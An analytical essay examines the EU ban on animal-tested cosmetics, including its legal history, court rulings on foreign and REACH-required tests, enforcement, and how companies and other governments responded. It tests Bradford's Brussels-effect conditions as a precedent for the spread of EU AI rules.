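# The EU Ban on Animal-Tested Cosmetics as a Precedent for the Global Spread of EU AI Rules

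## What the ban forbids and why it is cited as a Brussels effect

The European Union's ban on animal-tested cosmetics consists of two prohibitions in EU cosmetics law that took effect in stages between 2004 and 2013. The testing ban forbids animal tests for cosmetics inside the EU. The marketing ban forbids selling in the EU any cosmetic tested on animals to meet EU cosmetics law, wherever the test took place. Both cover everyday products such as soap, shampoo and toothpaste as well as perfume and make-up.

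Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, cites the ban as a case of the "Brussels effect", her name for the way market forces carry EU rules beyond Europe. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can spread its rules this way without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) later used the theory in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* to forecast whether EU rules on AI would spread in the same way.

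### How a cosmetic reaches the EU market

EU law makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of their cosmetics. Ordinary cosmetics can go on sale without an authority's approval, but each product needs a safety assessment with documented evidence on the properties of every ingredient, which the authorities can ask to see. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013), the assessment must cover several endpoints, which are the particular kinds of harm that safety tests look for, such as an allergy, or cancer after repeated use.

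Most of this evidence concerns ingredients, and each ingredient needs only one set of tests. The tests typically take place two or three years before a product reaches the shops. The manufacturer does not have to run them and often gets the data from the ingredient's supplier, publications or databanks. About 90% of cosmetic ingredients also have other uses, such as in medicines, detergents or food, so much of the evidence comes from tests done for other purposes.

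Other parts of EU cosmetics law govern what a product may contain. Colorants, preservatives and UV filters are allowed only if they appear on EU lists of permitted substances, and further lists prohibit or restrict many ingredients. The Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety, which advises the Commission, assesses the risks before a substance goes on a list. Such rules lead companies to change their products' ingredients. In one case the Commission describes, a supplier withdrew a UV filter rather than pay for the extra tests that the committee's review required, and a manufacturer then had to change 12 skin-care formulas at a cost of €60,000 to €120,000. The animal-testing ban limits how a company may show that an ingredient is safe, but takes no ingredient off the permitted lists.

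National authorities enforce both sets of rules through spot checks on products already on the market. To enforce the ban, they rely mainly on the product information file, which the company responsible for the product must keep. The European Commission's *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) explains that this file must record any animal testing that the manufacturer, its agents or its suppliers did for the product or its ingredients, including tests required by non-EU law. The file also contains the safety report, which identifies the source of the toxicological information, so an inspector can see whether the company relied on animal data. These checks depend on companies keeping honest records, and the Commission acknowledged a risk of abuse. In early 2013, four years after the marketing ban began to apply, the Commission knew of no product that a national authority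 had taken off the market because of it.

### The two bans and their dates

The testing ban has applied to finished cosmetic products since 11 September 2004 and to ingredients, alone or in combination, since 11 March 2009. The marketing ban also began on 11 March 2009, but only for some endpoints, including skin irritation, eye irritation, acute toxicity and damage to genes. The European Commission gives a later date, 11 March 2013, for the hardest endpoints: repeated-dose toxicity (harm from continued exposure, a category in which the Commission's impact assessment includes skin allergy and cancer), reproductive toxicity, and toxicokinetics (how a substance moves through the body and leaves it). The Cosmetics Regulation replaced the Cosmetics Directive on 11 July 2013 and kept the same provisions.

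The EU needed both bans because a testing ban alone could move a test abroad without preventing it. Between 2009 and 2013, nobody could lawfully test a cosmetic ingredient on animals in the EU, but a company could commission a reproductive toxicity test in another country and use the result in its EU safety assessment. The marketing ban ended this for new tests in March 2013, though companies may still rely on animal data from before the relevant date. The marketing ban covers only tests done "in order to meet the requirements" of EU cosmetics law, a phrase whose meaning companies and regulators later disputed in court.

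Both bans apply even where no alternative method, meaning a safety test that uses no live animals, is available. In 2013 several endpoints still had no complete replacement, including some that the marketing ban had covered since 2009. A manufacturer who cannot show that an ingredient is safe without new animal data cannot sell the product, and the Commission therefore maintained that the ban does not lower consumer protection. By 2013 the scientific committee had already met its first cases in which it could not reach a firm opinion on a substance because data on the 2009 endpoints were missing or insufficient. The Commission described cosmetics law as the only EU legislation that prohibits animal testing whether or not alternatives exist. REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, allows animal tests as a last resort.

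### Postponements from 1993 to 2003

The EU first legislated for a marketing ban in 1993, in Directive 93/35/EEC, which set a start date of 1 January 1998. The date had no scientific basis, since the EU had founded its centre for validating alternative methods only the year before and no validated method yet existed. Under the directive, the Commission would propose a delay of at least two years if alternatives were not ready.

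They were not, and in 1997 the Commission postponed the ban to June 2000. It then postponed the ban again, to 30 June 2002, because a larger reform was still before the legislature. That reform became Directive 2003/15/EC, which set the dates of 2004, 2009 and 2013.

The Commission had proposed replacing the marketing ban with a testing ban that would cover finished products first and ingredients later, with the ban on ingredient tests delayed for as long as alternatives were lacking. It argued that alternatives were scarce and that a ban on sales would be hard to enforce. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, instead imposed both bans and made the 2009 date apply regardless of scientific progress. They also ended the Commission's power to grant postponements on its own, so any further change would need their agreement. France challenged the directive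 before the EU's Court of Justice, which held the case inadmissible. Under the Commission's version, EU law would have governed laboratories in Europe but left importers free to rely on animal tests done elsewhere.

### Why the Commission kept the 2013 date

Under the 2003 directive, if alternatives for the last group of endpoints were not going to be ready by 2013, the Commission had to report this and propose legislation. Thirty-nine experts nominated by governments, industry, the scientific committee and animal welfare groups reviewed the science, and in September 2011 the Commission reported that full replacement would not be possible in time. For skin allergy, the experts expected development to take another seven to nine years, and validation and regulatory acceptance a further three to six. They could give no date for repeated-dose toxicity, cancer, reproductive toxicity or toxicokinetics.

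The Commission then considered three options: letting the ban take effect, postponing it, or keeping the date but allowing exceptions. The possible postponements included a seven-year delay with a review at the end, a delay only for the endpoints that companies tested most, and an open-ended delay under which the ban would apply to each endpoint once a validated alternative existed. Under the plan for exceptions, a manufacturer could have asked to use animal data for an innovative ingredient with a significant benefit for consumers or the environment, if no other method could supply the data in reasonable time. The Commission guessed that it would grant 10 to 15 such requests a year.

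Industry wanted the ban postponed, preferably with no fixed end date. The cosmetics regulators of the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Poland also wanted a postponement, and the scientific committee considered an extension the logical course. The Chinese authorities, who in many cases required animal data for cosmetics, also wrote in support of delay. Animal welfare organisations and the Austrian and Swedish regulators opposed any change, arguing that the ban was an ethical decision and that economic costs were no reason to revisit it. One petition to keep the date drew 350,000 signatures.

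The economic evidence was weak on both sides. Large companies forecast losing between 3% and 20% of turnover in the first two years, a range too wide to be very useful, and the Commission had no independent data to check it against. Animal welfare groups replied that companies could keep innovating with existing ingredients, as some already did. Nobody had documented major harm from the 2009 ban, but the Commission cautioned that this was weak evidence, because ingredients are tested years before the products appear and any effects would show up late.

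On 11 March 2013, the day the last stage took effect, the Commission announced that it would not propose changing the ban. It thought another delay would go against the choice of the Parliament and the Council, which had set the date knowing that alternatives might not be ready. It also feared that softening the ban would weaken the effort to develop alternatives, and pointed to the growing number of validated methods since 2003 and to reconstructed human skin, which other industries had begun to use. The deadline was not the only cause of this progress, since the Commission had also made about €238 million available for such research between 2007 and 2011. Exceptions would mainly have helped large manufacturers able to gather the evidence, and would have left the Commission to decide what counts as a significant benefit, for which it saw no objective test.

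The Commission's remaining reason was that it wanted the EU to set an example "with positive impact beyond Europe". It promised to make alternative methods part of the EU's trade and international agenda.

### The theory and its five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, distinguishes two ways an EU rule can spread. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow the rule outside the EU although no local law requires it. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt laws influenced by the rule. In Bradford's original account, the first leads to the second when exporters who already bear the cost of the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, broadens the de jure effect to include governments that copy EU rules because the rules are detailed, exist in many languages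 and come with technical help.

A de facto Brussels effect occurs when a foreign company follows an EU rule for its sales outside Europe as well as within it. A company that follows the rule only for its European sales is just complying with local law. Bradford sets out five conditions for a rule to spread in this way.

- **Market size:** the jurisdiction must have so many well-off consumers that foreign producers cannot afford to give them up.
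- **Regulatory capacity:** it must have institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, if necessary by shutting offenders out of the market.
- **Preference for strict rules:** its public and politicians must want standards at least as demanding as anyone else's, because the strictest standard is the one that prevails.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules must apply to something that cannot move away to escape them, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
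- **Non-divisibility:** companies must find it impossible, or not worth the cost, to keep different standards for different markets.

Non-divisibility, in Bradford's words, "does the most analytical work", because it determines whether companies adopt a rule globally or comply with it only locally. It has several sources. A merger cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another. An internet company may be unable to separate its European data from the rest. A manufacturer may save money by running a single production line, or want its brand to have the same reputation everywhere. Without such pressures, companies follow different standards in different markets. Bradford's examples are wages and working hours, which a multinational can easily set country by country.

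Cosmetics easily meet the first three conditions. According to Commission figures, Europeans bought cosmetics worth €71.8 billion in 2010, almost half the world market, and in 2013 no other region had bans as strict. Whether the target is inelastic depends on the ban. A company can move the animal tests covered by the testing ban to a laboratory abroad, but it cannot move the European consumers whose purchases the marketing ban covers.

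Non-divisibility is much less certain. The Commission thought companies could keep different product lines, or different safety assessments, for the EU and for other markets, though it expected only a few larger companies to do so. But large companies held about 70% of the European market, so even a few of them could account for a significant share of it.

The 2013 decision also fits one part of the theory poorly. Bradford describes the EU's influence abroad as largely an unintended by-product of building its internal market, and she separates market-driven spread from diplomacy and trade negotiation. With the cosmetics ban, the Commission intended to influence other countries through its trade policy. A similar law elsewhere might therefore result partly from persuasion, and its existence alone would not show that market forces contributed to it.

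### What Bradford says about the ban

Bradford discusses the ban in chapter 7, on the environment, of her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*. In the short version of the chapter that she published at the book's launch, she lists the ban under animal welfare as "another prominent example" of EU regulation and describes it in one sentence: "Since 2013, no cosmetics tested on animals can be marketed in the EU." She concludes that the chapter's examples, which also include electronic waste and climate change, have "subsequently been externalized through the Brussels Effect".

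The sentence on content describes a broader ban than the law imposes. Companies can legally sell cosmetics in the EU that contain ingredients tested on animals before the deadline or, in the Commission's view, tested later to comply with legislation unrelated to cosmetics. In that version, Bradford also gives no evidence for the claim about spread, naming no cosmetics company outside Europe that gave up animal testing because of the ban and no government that copied it.

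Bradford's evidence about cosmetics companies in *Exporting Standards* concerns REACH. Drawing on work by the political scientist David Vogel, she reports that Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply with REACH, and that Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95% of its production. These are good examples of non-divisibility, since a company that has changed a formula for Europe saves money by using it everywhere. They do not show that any of the four companies stopped testing on animals. REACH can itself require animal tests, and a company could sell one REACH-compliant cream worldwide while keeping a safety file without new animal data for the EU and another with animal data for China.

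## What animal testing outside Europe the sales ban reaches

The prohibitions in Article 18 of the Cosmetics Regulation apply only to animal tests done "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". That phrase determines whether a company may keep one safety file for Europe and another for China. It limits both the marketing ban, which prohibits sales, and the testing ban, which prohibits carrying out tests. Each ban has one prohibition for finished products and another for ingredients. In *The Queen on the application of European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2014), England's High Court of Justice referred the dispute over the phrase to the EU's Court of Justice.

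The phrase could refer to the reason for a test or to the use a company makes of it. If a laboratory doses rats because the Chinese authorities want the data, EU law is not the reason for the test. But if the manufacturer then uses the results in its EU safety assessment, they help to meet a requirement of EU law.

### How lawyers read the phrase before 2016

The European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, which represents ingredient manufacturers in the EU, argued that only the reason for the test counted, so products containing an ingredient tested to satisfy a foreign law stayed lawful in Europe. Two animal welfare groups, the European Coalition to End Animal Experiments and the British organisation now called Cruelty Free International, thought any animal test on an ingredient should keep it out of EU cosmetics, whether or not the company needed the data to prove safety.

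The welfare groups could point to an opinion from France's failed challenge to the 2003 directive. Advocate General Geelhoed, who advised the Court of Justice before it ruled, wrote that the ban applied equally to tests done to comply with other legislation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-592/14, European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* quotes his further view that the marketing ban covered tests outside Europe, because companies would "by their nature" do them to meet public health requirements. The Court dismissed the case without ruling on this reading.

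The British government argued that the ban covered tests done to comply with the Cosmetics Regulation and equivalent foreign laws. It cited the European Commission's 2013 communication in support, although the Commission's position was somewhat different. The Commission thought that a company triggered the marketing ban by relying on animal data in its safety assessment, not merely by testing, and that companies could rely on data from tests clearly motivated by laws on other subjects, such as REACH. It acknowledged that only the Court could settle the matter, and it listed the uncertainty among the possible reasons why the 2009 stage of the ban had caused so little visible disruption.

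### The Court of Justice's ruling

Three members of the ingredients federation had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU because China and Japan required the data. They kept the ingredients out of European cosmetics because they did not know whether selling them there would be lawful. Breaching the sales ban was a criminal offence in the United Kingdom, and the federation asked the High Court to declare that its members would not commit an offence by selling the ingredients. Mr Justice Lewis thought it wrong to make a manufacturer risk prosecution to find out what the law meant, and in December 2014 he referred the case to the Court of Justice.

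Lewis asked whether Article 18 barred products whose ingredients companies had tested abroad to meet foreign law. He also asked whether it mattered if the EU safety assessment used the data, if the foreign law concerned cosmetic safety, or if anyone could have foreseen a sale in Europe at the time of the test. Advocate General Bobek, whose opinion appears in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* entry on the case, proposed that the answer should depend on whether the assessment used the data.

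The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same approach in its judgment of 21 September 2016 in case C-592/14, summarised in its press release *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016). The Cosmetics Regulation requires companies to demonstrate in a safety report that their products are safe. A test therefore counts as done to meet the regulation's requirements only if the company relies on its results in that report. It does not matter whether a foreign law required the test or where it was done. The Court reasoned that letting companies get around the ban by testing in other countries would seriously compromise the aim of promoting alternative methods.

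EU law may therefore bar a product if the company relies on a foreign animal test, conducted after the relevant deadline, to prove the product's safety for EU sale. If the company proves safety by other means, the foreign test does not bar the product. This differs from what either side wanted. The federation's reading would have let a company commission one animal test for China and use the results in Europe too, while the welfare groups' reading would have closed Europe to any ingredient tested for China.

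The ruling depends on what a company writes in a report, so enforcement depends on inspectors reading those reports, which they have done unevenly. The European Commission's *Development, validation and legal acceptance of methods alternative to animal testing* (2018) reports that no member state had an inspection programme dedicated to the bans, and that three did not monitor compliance at all. Four states described imported cosmetics whose files lacked information from suppliers outside the EU. Another said that long supply chains made it difficult to verify a company's declaration that nobody had tested on animals. One country found two infringements and told the companies to correct them. So few cases could mean that companies comply, or that inspectors seldom look closely.

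### The conflict with REACH

The 2016 case concerned foreign cosmetics laws, but a harder conflict arose inside the EU, where REACH required animal tests on ingredients used only in cosmetics. Symrise, a German chemicals company, had registered two such ingredients, the sunscreen filters homosalate and 2-ethylhexyl salicylate. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which checks companies' REACH registrations, told Symrise to supply further animal studies on both. For 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, these included a study of prenatal development in rats or rabbits, a reproductive study in rats and a study of sexual development in fish. Campaigners quoted in PoliticsHome's *European Court decision renders ban on animal testing for cosmetics meaningless* estimated that the tests on the two filters would use more than 5,500 animals.

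Symrise took the case to ECHA's Board of Appeal. REACH applies "without prejudice" to cosmetics law on vertebrate testing, and Symrise read this to mean that ECHA could not demand animal tests for human health on an ingredient used only in cosmetics. It accepted that REACH applied in full to environmental tests, which cosmetics law does not cover.

The board rejected both appeals on 18 August 2020. ECHA's *Board of Appeal decisions concerning vertebrate animal testing on cosmetic ingredients* (2020) explains that REACH has no automatic exemption for cosmetic ingredients, and that the Cosmetics Regulation does not stop companies from testing to comply with REACH. To avoid a test, a company must justify an "adaptation", for example by showing that people have no more than negligible exposure to the substance at any stage of its life cycle. Symrise had not made that case. Andrew Fasey, the board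 member who acted as rapporteur, said he did not expect everyone to agree entirely with the decisions.

The agency defended the tests as a protection for workers. Cosmetics law protects the people who use a product, whereas REACH also covers the workers who make it, who may breathe in or swallow a substance every day. Symrise replied that consumers have the greater exposure, because they deliberately and repeatedly put sunscreen on their skin, while factory workers wear protective equipment. Unilever, which intervened on Symrise's side, commissioned consultants to study its plant at Buxtehude in Germany. They estimated that workers' exposure was probably about one-eighth of consumers'.

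The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed Symrise's challenges on 22 November 2023. In its *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2023) on 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, the court answered that a filter may be safe to apply to the skin occasionally but not safe to inhale or ingest daily over a long period. It did not find that the workers were actually at greater risk. It set aside Unilever's study because it dated from after the board's decision, and noted that ECHA had not ruled out accepting such evidence in support of an adaptation.

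The judgment also narrowed the testing ban to tests whose results appear in the safety report, because the testing ban and the marketing ban use the same words and the judges gave them the same meaning. This is an odd way to read a ban on carrying out tests, because a laboratory usually finishes the test before anyone writes the report. Under this reading, a company can lawfully test a cosmetics-only ingredient on animals inside the EU when REACH requires it.

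Animal welfare groups objected that the EU was requiring tests it had promised to end. Humane Society International dismissed the studies as "tick-box" requirements in *European Chemicals Agency ruling undercuts historic cosmetic animal testing ban*. PETA told the General Court that a company could now describe a cosmetic as free of animal testing even after one of its ingredients had gone through a full set of REACH tests. The judges refused to consider the point because nobody had raised it before the board. The groups' objection is strongest for ingredients like Symrise's, since the animals die only so that a substance can stay in cosmetics. ECHA answers that the people who make cosmetics also need protection, and that cosmetics law does not provide it.

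### The dispute in late 2026

Symrise does not appear to have appealed to the Court of Justice. Cruelty Free International's *We call for strengthening of Cosmetic Products Regulation* (2026), published in March, cites the 2023 judgment but mentions no appeal. Campaigners have turned to the legislature instead. More than 1.2 million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative to strengthen the ban, and the Commission responded by promising a roadmap for replacing animal tests on chemicals. The EU had adopted the roadmap by June 2026, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU roadmap on safety testing reinforces shift towards animal-free science* (2026), but a roadmap does not change REACH's requirements.

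In December 2025, nine members of the European Parliament and 14 organisations wrote to the Commission asking it to reinforce the bans. Personal Care Insights' *EU pressured to uphold cruelty-free cosmetics amid regulatory revisions* reports that Cruelty Free Europe, a campaign group, wants the Cosmetics Regulation to state that its bans override other chemicals laws. In its reply, the Commission reaffirmed "the importance of upholding the ban", but that does not settle which law should prevail.

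Cruelty Free International expected proposals to revise both the Cosmetics Regulation and REACH during 2026. The EU amended the Cosmetics Regulation that autumn through a package called Omnibus VI, which Parliament adopted on 22 October. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported the governments' approval on 19 November. The main change for cosmetics, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU: Parliament approves simpler rules on CMR substances in cosmetics* (2026), gives manufacturers more time to withdraw products containing certain hazardous substances. This change concerns ingredients and leaves the conflict over testing unresolved. On REACH, PETA UK's *Action Needed! Sign Open Letter Calling for a Crackdown on Animal Experiments* accuses EU leaders of failing to follow through on promised reform. The 2023 judgment therefore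 still governs the overlap between the two laws.

### One ingredient, four cases

Suppose a company develops a moisturising ingredient, has it tested on rats for reproductive toxicity, and wants to sell a cream containing it in the EU. The sales ban's cut-off date for reproductive toxicity tests is 11 March 2013.

| Reason for the test | Proof of safety in the EU | Can the company sell the cream in the EU? |
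|---|---|---|
| (a) A foreign cosmetics regulator required it, after the cut-off date | The rat results | No. The company is relying on animal data that the marketing ban excludes. |
| (b) A foreign cosmetics regulator required it, after the cut-off date | Other evidence | Yes. The company records the test in its product information file but does not rely on it. |
| (c) REACH required it, after the cut-off date | Other evidence | Yes. A test done for REACH does not in itself trigger the ban. |
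| (d) Any reason, before the cut-off date | The rat results | Yes. Companies may go on using data from before the deadline. |

The rats, the ingredient and the cream are the same in cases (a) and (b). A company in case (a) can move to case (b) if it finds other proof of safety. This may be difficult for reproductive toxicity, which the Commission still listed in 2018 among the endpoints for which alternative methods could not fully replace animal tests.

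Case (c) would be less certain if the company used the REACH results to prove safety. The Commission's 2013 position would allow this. But the General Court read Article 18 as prohibiting reliance on animal results in the safety report and stated no exception for REACH. A cautious company would put the REACH study in its information file and base the safety report on other evidence.

The company also cannot ignore an unfavourable result. Article 10 of the regulation, quoted in *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients v Secretary of State* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016), requires the company to update the safety report as relevant information emerges. If a REACH study contradicts the report, the company may have to stop selling the product. The General Court accepted this, reasoning that the sale would end because of the study's findings, not because the study was carried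 out. New animal data can therefore force a company to withdraw a cosmetic from the EU market, even where the company could not rely on such data to start selling it.

### One formula, separate evidence

The law firm Bristows read the 2016 ruling as allowing companies to sell cosmetics in the EU if they do not rely on animal test results there. A company can therefore give a foreign regulator the animal data it demands for a cream, and give European inspectors a safety report on the same cream based on other evidence.

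This matters for Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, because companies can divide their evidence between markets without dividing their products. A company that reformulates for Europe can save money by selling the new formula everywhere. The animal-testing ban creates no such saving, because the extra work is in the safety files and the factory can go on making the same cream for everyone. Under the welfare groups' reading, a company that tested an ingredient on animals for China would have had to leave it out of its European products, and so would have had to choose between the markets or make two formulas.

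Sometimes a company cannot keep new animal data out of its EU safety file, because that data is its only proof of safety. A public promise to end animal testing is also harder to limit to one market than a safety file is. Unilever told the General Court that the REACH tests would make it impossible to keep its commitments to end animal testing, but the judges considered this argument irrelevant to the meaning of the law.

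The ban's reach also depends on what evidence other regulators accept. In 2013 the Commission described the United States as letting manufacturers of ordinary cosmetics choose their own evidence of safety, so a company could use its European file there and save the cost of an animal test.

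## What companies and other governments did

Companies changed their products worldwide after EU cosmetics law changed, but the best-documented changes concerned ingredients rather than animal testing. Bradford's examples of Revlon, Unilever, L'Oréal and Estée Lauder come from Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a comparison of how Europe and the United States regulate health, safety and environmental risks. Bradford presents them as responses to REACH. Letters the companies wrote in 2004 suggest that at least L'Oréal and Revlon were responding instead to the EU's ban on hazardous cosmetic ingredients.

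### Which rule led companies to reformulate

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/15/EC* (2003) set the dates of the animal-testing ban and also required companies to stop using chemicals known or strongly suspected to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. Companies had until 1 January 2005 to stop selling products that contained them. The chemicals included DBP and DEHP, two phthalates used in some nail polishes, hair sprays and fragrances.

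American health and environmental groups founded the Campaign for Safe Cosmetics in 2004. Its *Market Shift* (2011) says they did so out of anger that the EU had banned more than 1,100 substances from personal care products while the United States had banned or restricted 11. That September, the campaign named L'Oréal, Revlon and Unilever in a full-page advertisement in *USA Today* and asked them whether they would remove the chemicals everywhere they sold their products.

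CosmeticsDesign's *Cosmetic giants remove toxic chemicals* (2005) quotes the replies. Revlon wrote on 20 December 2004 that everything it sold complied with the directive. L'Oréal wrote the next day that all its products, in every country, met the directive's requirements. Unilever answered only that it did not use DBP or DEHP. As New Hope Network (2008) noted, it did not say what it would do about more than 1,000 other chemicals on the EU's list.

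The EU adopted REACH in December 2006, two years after these letters. L'Oréal and Revlon may have made similar promises about REACH later, but their 2004 statements match Bradford's description so closely that Bradford probably named the wrong law. Unilever's reply does not support the claim that the company reformulated all its products.

The claim that Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard also needs care, because a company can use one standard everywhere without meeting the EU's. The Rose Sheet's *The Campaign for Safe Cosmetics* reports that in 2007 campaigners cited tests of two of the company's perfumes, Clinique Happy and Estée Lauder Beautiful. The tests found DEHP in both the American and the European samples, although the EU had banned it.

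Pressure from campaigners contributed to the changes, along with market forces. According to Grist's *Two major cosmetic companies will omit harmful chemicals from products*, the Breast Cancer Fund, a founding member of the campaign, persuaded Revlon and L'Oréal's American subsidiary to follow the EU rule in the United States. The companies already had to make compliant formulas for Europe, so the request was presumably easier to grant. They were less willing to go beyond EU law. The campaign's pledge also asked companies to replace other chemicals of concern within three years, and Katrina vanden Heuvel, the editor of *The Nation*, wrote that L'Oréal, Revlon and Estée Lauder had accepted only parts of the pledge.

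Other companies chose to make different products for different markets. Acronym Required's *Cosmetics and the FDA* (2007), a blog post and so a fairly weak source, describes Procter & Gamble as making its European products to European standards while spending $600,000 to lobby against similar rules in California. The Week's *6 beauty product ingredients banned in the EU* still finds differences between the ingredient lists of European and American products.

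Procter & Gamble's lobbying runs counter to Bradford's original account of the de jure effect, which predicts that exporters who comply with an EU rule will want it at home too. In *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, Heyen (2012) looked at whether American chemical producers lobbied for similar rules at home after REACH. REACH had some influence on the American debate, but the producers were not pressing for such rules, and Heyen concluded that the business case was probably too weak.

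### Where the animal tests went

The number of animals used to test cosmetics in the EU fell from 8,988 in 2004 to 1,510 in 2008 and 344 in 2009, according to the European Commission. Most of this fall came before March 2009, when the testing ban on ingredients took effect. The figures exclude tests outside the EU, where about 90% of cosmetics testing already took place in 2008. Many manufacturers had moved their testing years earlier, and some member states had national bans, including the United Kingdom from 1998.

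There were no reliable statistics on the tests abroad. The Commission estimated that they used between 15,000 and 27,000 animals a year, and it calculated the low and high figures in different ways.

The lower figure came from treating the 1,510 animals used in the EU in 2008 as 10% of the total. That implied about 13,590 animals elsewhere and about 15,000 altogether, all of which would have to be used outside the EU once the testing ban applied. Industry returns were a partial check on this estimate. Large cosmetics companies reported using 7,732 animals in 2010 in 185 tests for the endpoints with the 2013 deadline, and smaller companies reported using 160 animals in eight tests. Ingredient manufacturers did further tests.

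The higher figure, 26,836 animals, came from an animal welfare organisation. The organisation started from an estimate that laboratories outside the EU used about 58 million animals for all purposes in 2005, and assumed that cosmetics accounted for the same share as inside the EU. Its figure covers cosmetics testing for any market, while the lower figure is meant to cover testing for the EU, so the true number for the EU could well be near the bottom of the range.

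The Commission expected the marketing ban to spare only some of these animals. Suppliers often test an ingredient without a particular market in mind, and a company might still pay for a test that another country required. That choice would depend partly on the test's price, which ranged from €4,000 for a skin allergy test to about €780,000 for a cancer test. The estimate covers testing before the last stage of the ban, so it cannot show how much testing stopped afterwards.

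The Commission also forecast how many new ingredients companies would lose because of the ban. A large manufacturer used about 2,000 ingredients and added 80 a year. Eight of the 80 would typically be new to every industry, and the manufacturer could expect to lose them because nobody would have the necessary safety data. The other 72 would be new to cosmetics but already in use elsewhere, and in the worst case the manufacturer would lose 21 to 36 of them. The Commission thought the real loss would be considerably lower, because it had based the worst case on files submitted to its scientific committee, which often asks for more data than an ordinary safety assessment needs.

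In the worst case, the European market would lose 2,500 to 7,500 finished products a year, or 2.5% of the total. The range is wide because the Commission did not know whether there were 100,000 or 300,000 cosmetics on the market.

### China's demand for animal tests

A company that gave up animal testing entirely would have lost some sales outside Europe. In 2013 Japan required toxicological data for new ingredients in "quasi-drugs", a category that includes hair dyes and deodorants, some of which only animal tests could provide. The United States required animal tests for new active ingredients in products it regulates as over-the-counter drugs, such as sunscreens. China's requirements were broader, and its market was growing fast. The Commission cited a forecast that Chinese sales of premium cosmetics would double to $7 billion by 2015.

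Most large companies stayed in China. L'Oréal announced in 2013 that it no longer tested products or ingredients on animals anywhere in the world, except when authorities required it. Estée Lauder's policy had a similar exception. In 2012 PETA had removed Estée Lauder, Avon and Mary Kay from its list of companies that do not test on animals, because they were paying for tests in China.

Some brands stayed out of China because their customers cared about animal testing. Urban Decay, an American make-up brand, announced in 2012 that it would enter China, then dropped the plan within weeks, after protests. The Body Shop kept its stores out of mainland China while L'Oréal owned it, though L'Oréal sold other brands there. NARS, which belongs to the Japanese company Shiseido, entered China in 2017 despite its customers' objections. Revlon left at the end of 2013, but it was cutting costs and did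 not present its exit as a decision about animals.

All these choices were compatible with the EU ban, as long as the companies did not use the new Chinese test results to prove safety in Europe. L'Oréal could follow one policy at The Body Shop and another elsewhere because it was protecting the reputation of a single brand. The company as a whole could still sell in both Europe and China.

In June 2014, China stopped requiring pre-sale animal tests for ordinary cosmetics made there, such as shampoo and most make-up. It still required them for imports, which gave foreign companies a reason to manufacture in China. From May 2021, importers of ordinary cosmetics could also avoid the tests if they supplied a safety assessment and a certificate of good manufacturing practice from a government authority in the country of origin. The exemption did not cover products for children, products with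 certain new ingredients, or "special" cosmetics such as hair dyes and sunscreens. China has since required fuller safety assessments, and companies had until May 2025 to stop filing a simplified version.

These changes brought Chinese practice closer to Europe's, and European officials had worked for them. The Commission had raised animal testing in talks with the Chinese authorities, and France quickly set up a system for issuing the certificates. But the 2014 reform applied only to goods made in China, so it could also have been meant to help domestic manufacturers. Neither explanation involves the lobbying by exporters that Bradford's original theory describes.

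### Bans in other countries

Several governments have passed bans of their own. Some cover tests, some cover sales, and most have exceptions.

| Place | In force | Does it ban tests? | Does it restrict sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2007 (tests), January 2013 (sales) | Yes | Yes, including imports |
| India | May 2014 (tests), November 2014 (imports) | Yes | Yes, for imports |
| South Korea | February 2017 | Not directly | Yes, with exceptions where no alternative method exists or a foreign law requires the test |
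| California | January 2020 | Not directly | Yes, with an exception for tests that foreign regulators require |
| Australia | July 2020 | Not directly | No, but companies cannot use new animal data to introduce ingredients meant only for cosmetics |
| Canada | December 2023 | Yes | Yes, if the seller relies on new animal data to prove safety, with exceptions |
| Brazil | Law of July 2025 | Yes | Companies cannot use new animal data to get a product authorised, with exceptions |

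About a dozen US states had laws similar to California's by 2025.

Details in some of these laws suggest that their drafters knew the European one. California exempts foreign tests only if the manufacturer does not use the results to prove that the product is safe for sale in California, which is very close to the rule the Court of Justice adopted in 2016. Canada's sales ban also depends on whether the seller relies on animal data. Still, legislators in California and Canada had to deal with companies that also sold in China, and could have reached the same solution independently. South Korea makes an exception where no alternative to animal testing exists, an option the EU had considered and rejected.

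Campaigners and domestic politics clearly mattered too. Britain stopped cosmetics testing more than a decade before the EU's ban on ingredient tests took effect, and Israel's testing ban also preceded it. In Brazil, activists broke into a laboratory near São Paulo in October 2013 and took about 180 beagles. The laboratory worked mainly on medicines, but the raid made animal testing a national controversy, and the state of São Paulo banned cosmetics testing three months later. A national ban followed only in 2025, long after the last stage of the EU ban. Pressure from the European market does not easily explain either the raid or the delay.

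The best evidence for Bradford's lobbying mechanism is that large companies later joined the campaign. In 2018 Unilever backed Humane Society International's effort to ban animal testing of cosmetics worldwide. Procter & Gamble did the same in 2019, and the main American cosmetics trade association supported a federal bill that year. These companies already had to prove safety in Europe without new animal data, so they stood to gain if other countries accepted the same evidence. Procter & Gamble's support is especially striking because it had reportedly resisted ingredient rules in California. But the companies joined after India, Israel and South Korea had acted, and they also had public reputations to protect.

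The EU ban probably helped campaigners most as an example. After 2013 they could point to a large market where companies kept selling cosmetics under a strict ban. This fits Bradford's later, broader account of the de jure effect, which includes simple copying.

### How well the ban fits Bradford's conditions

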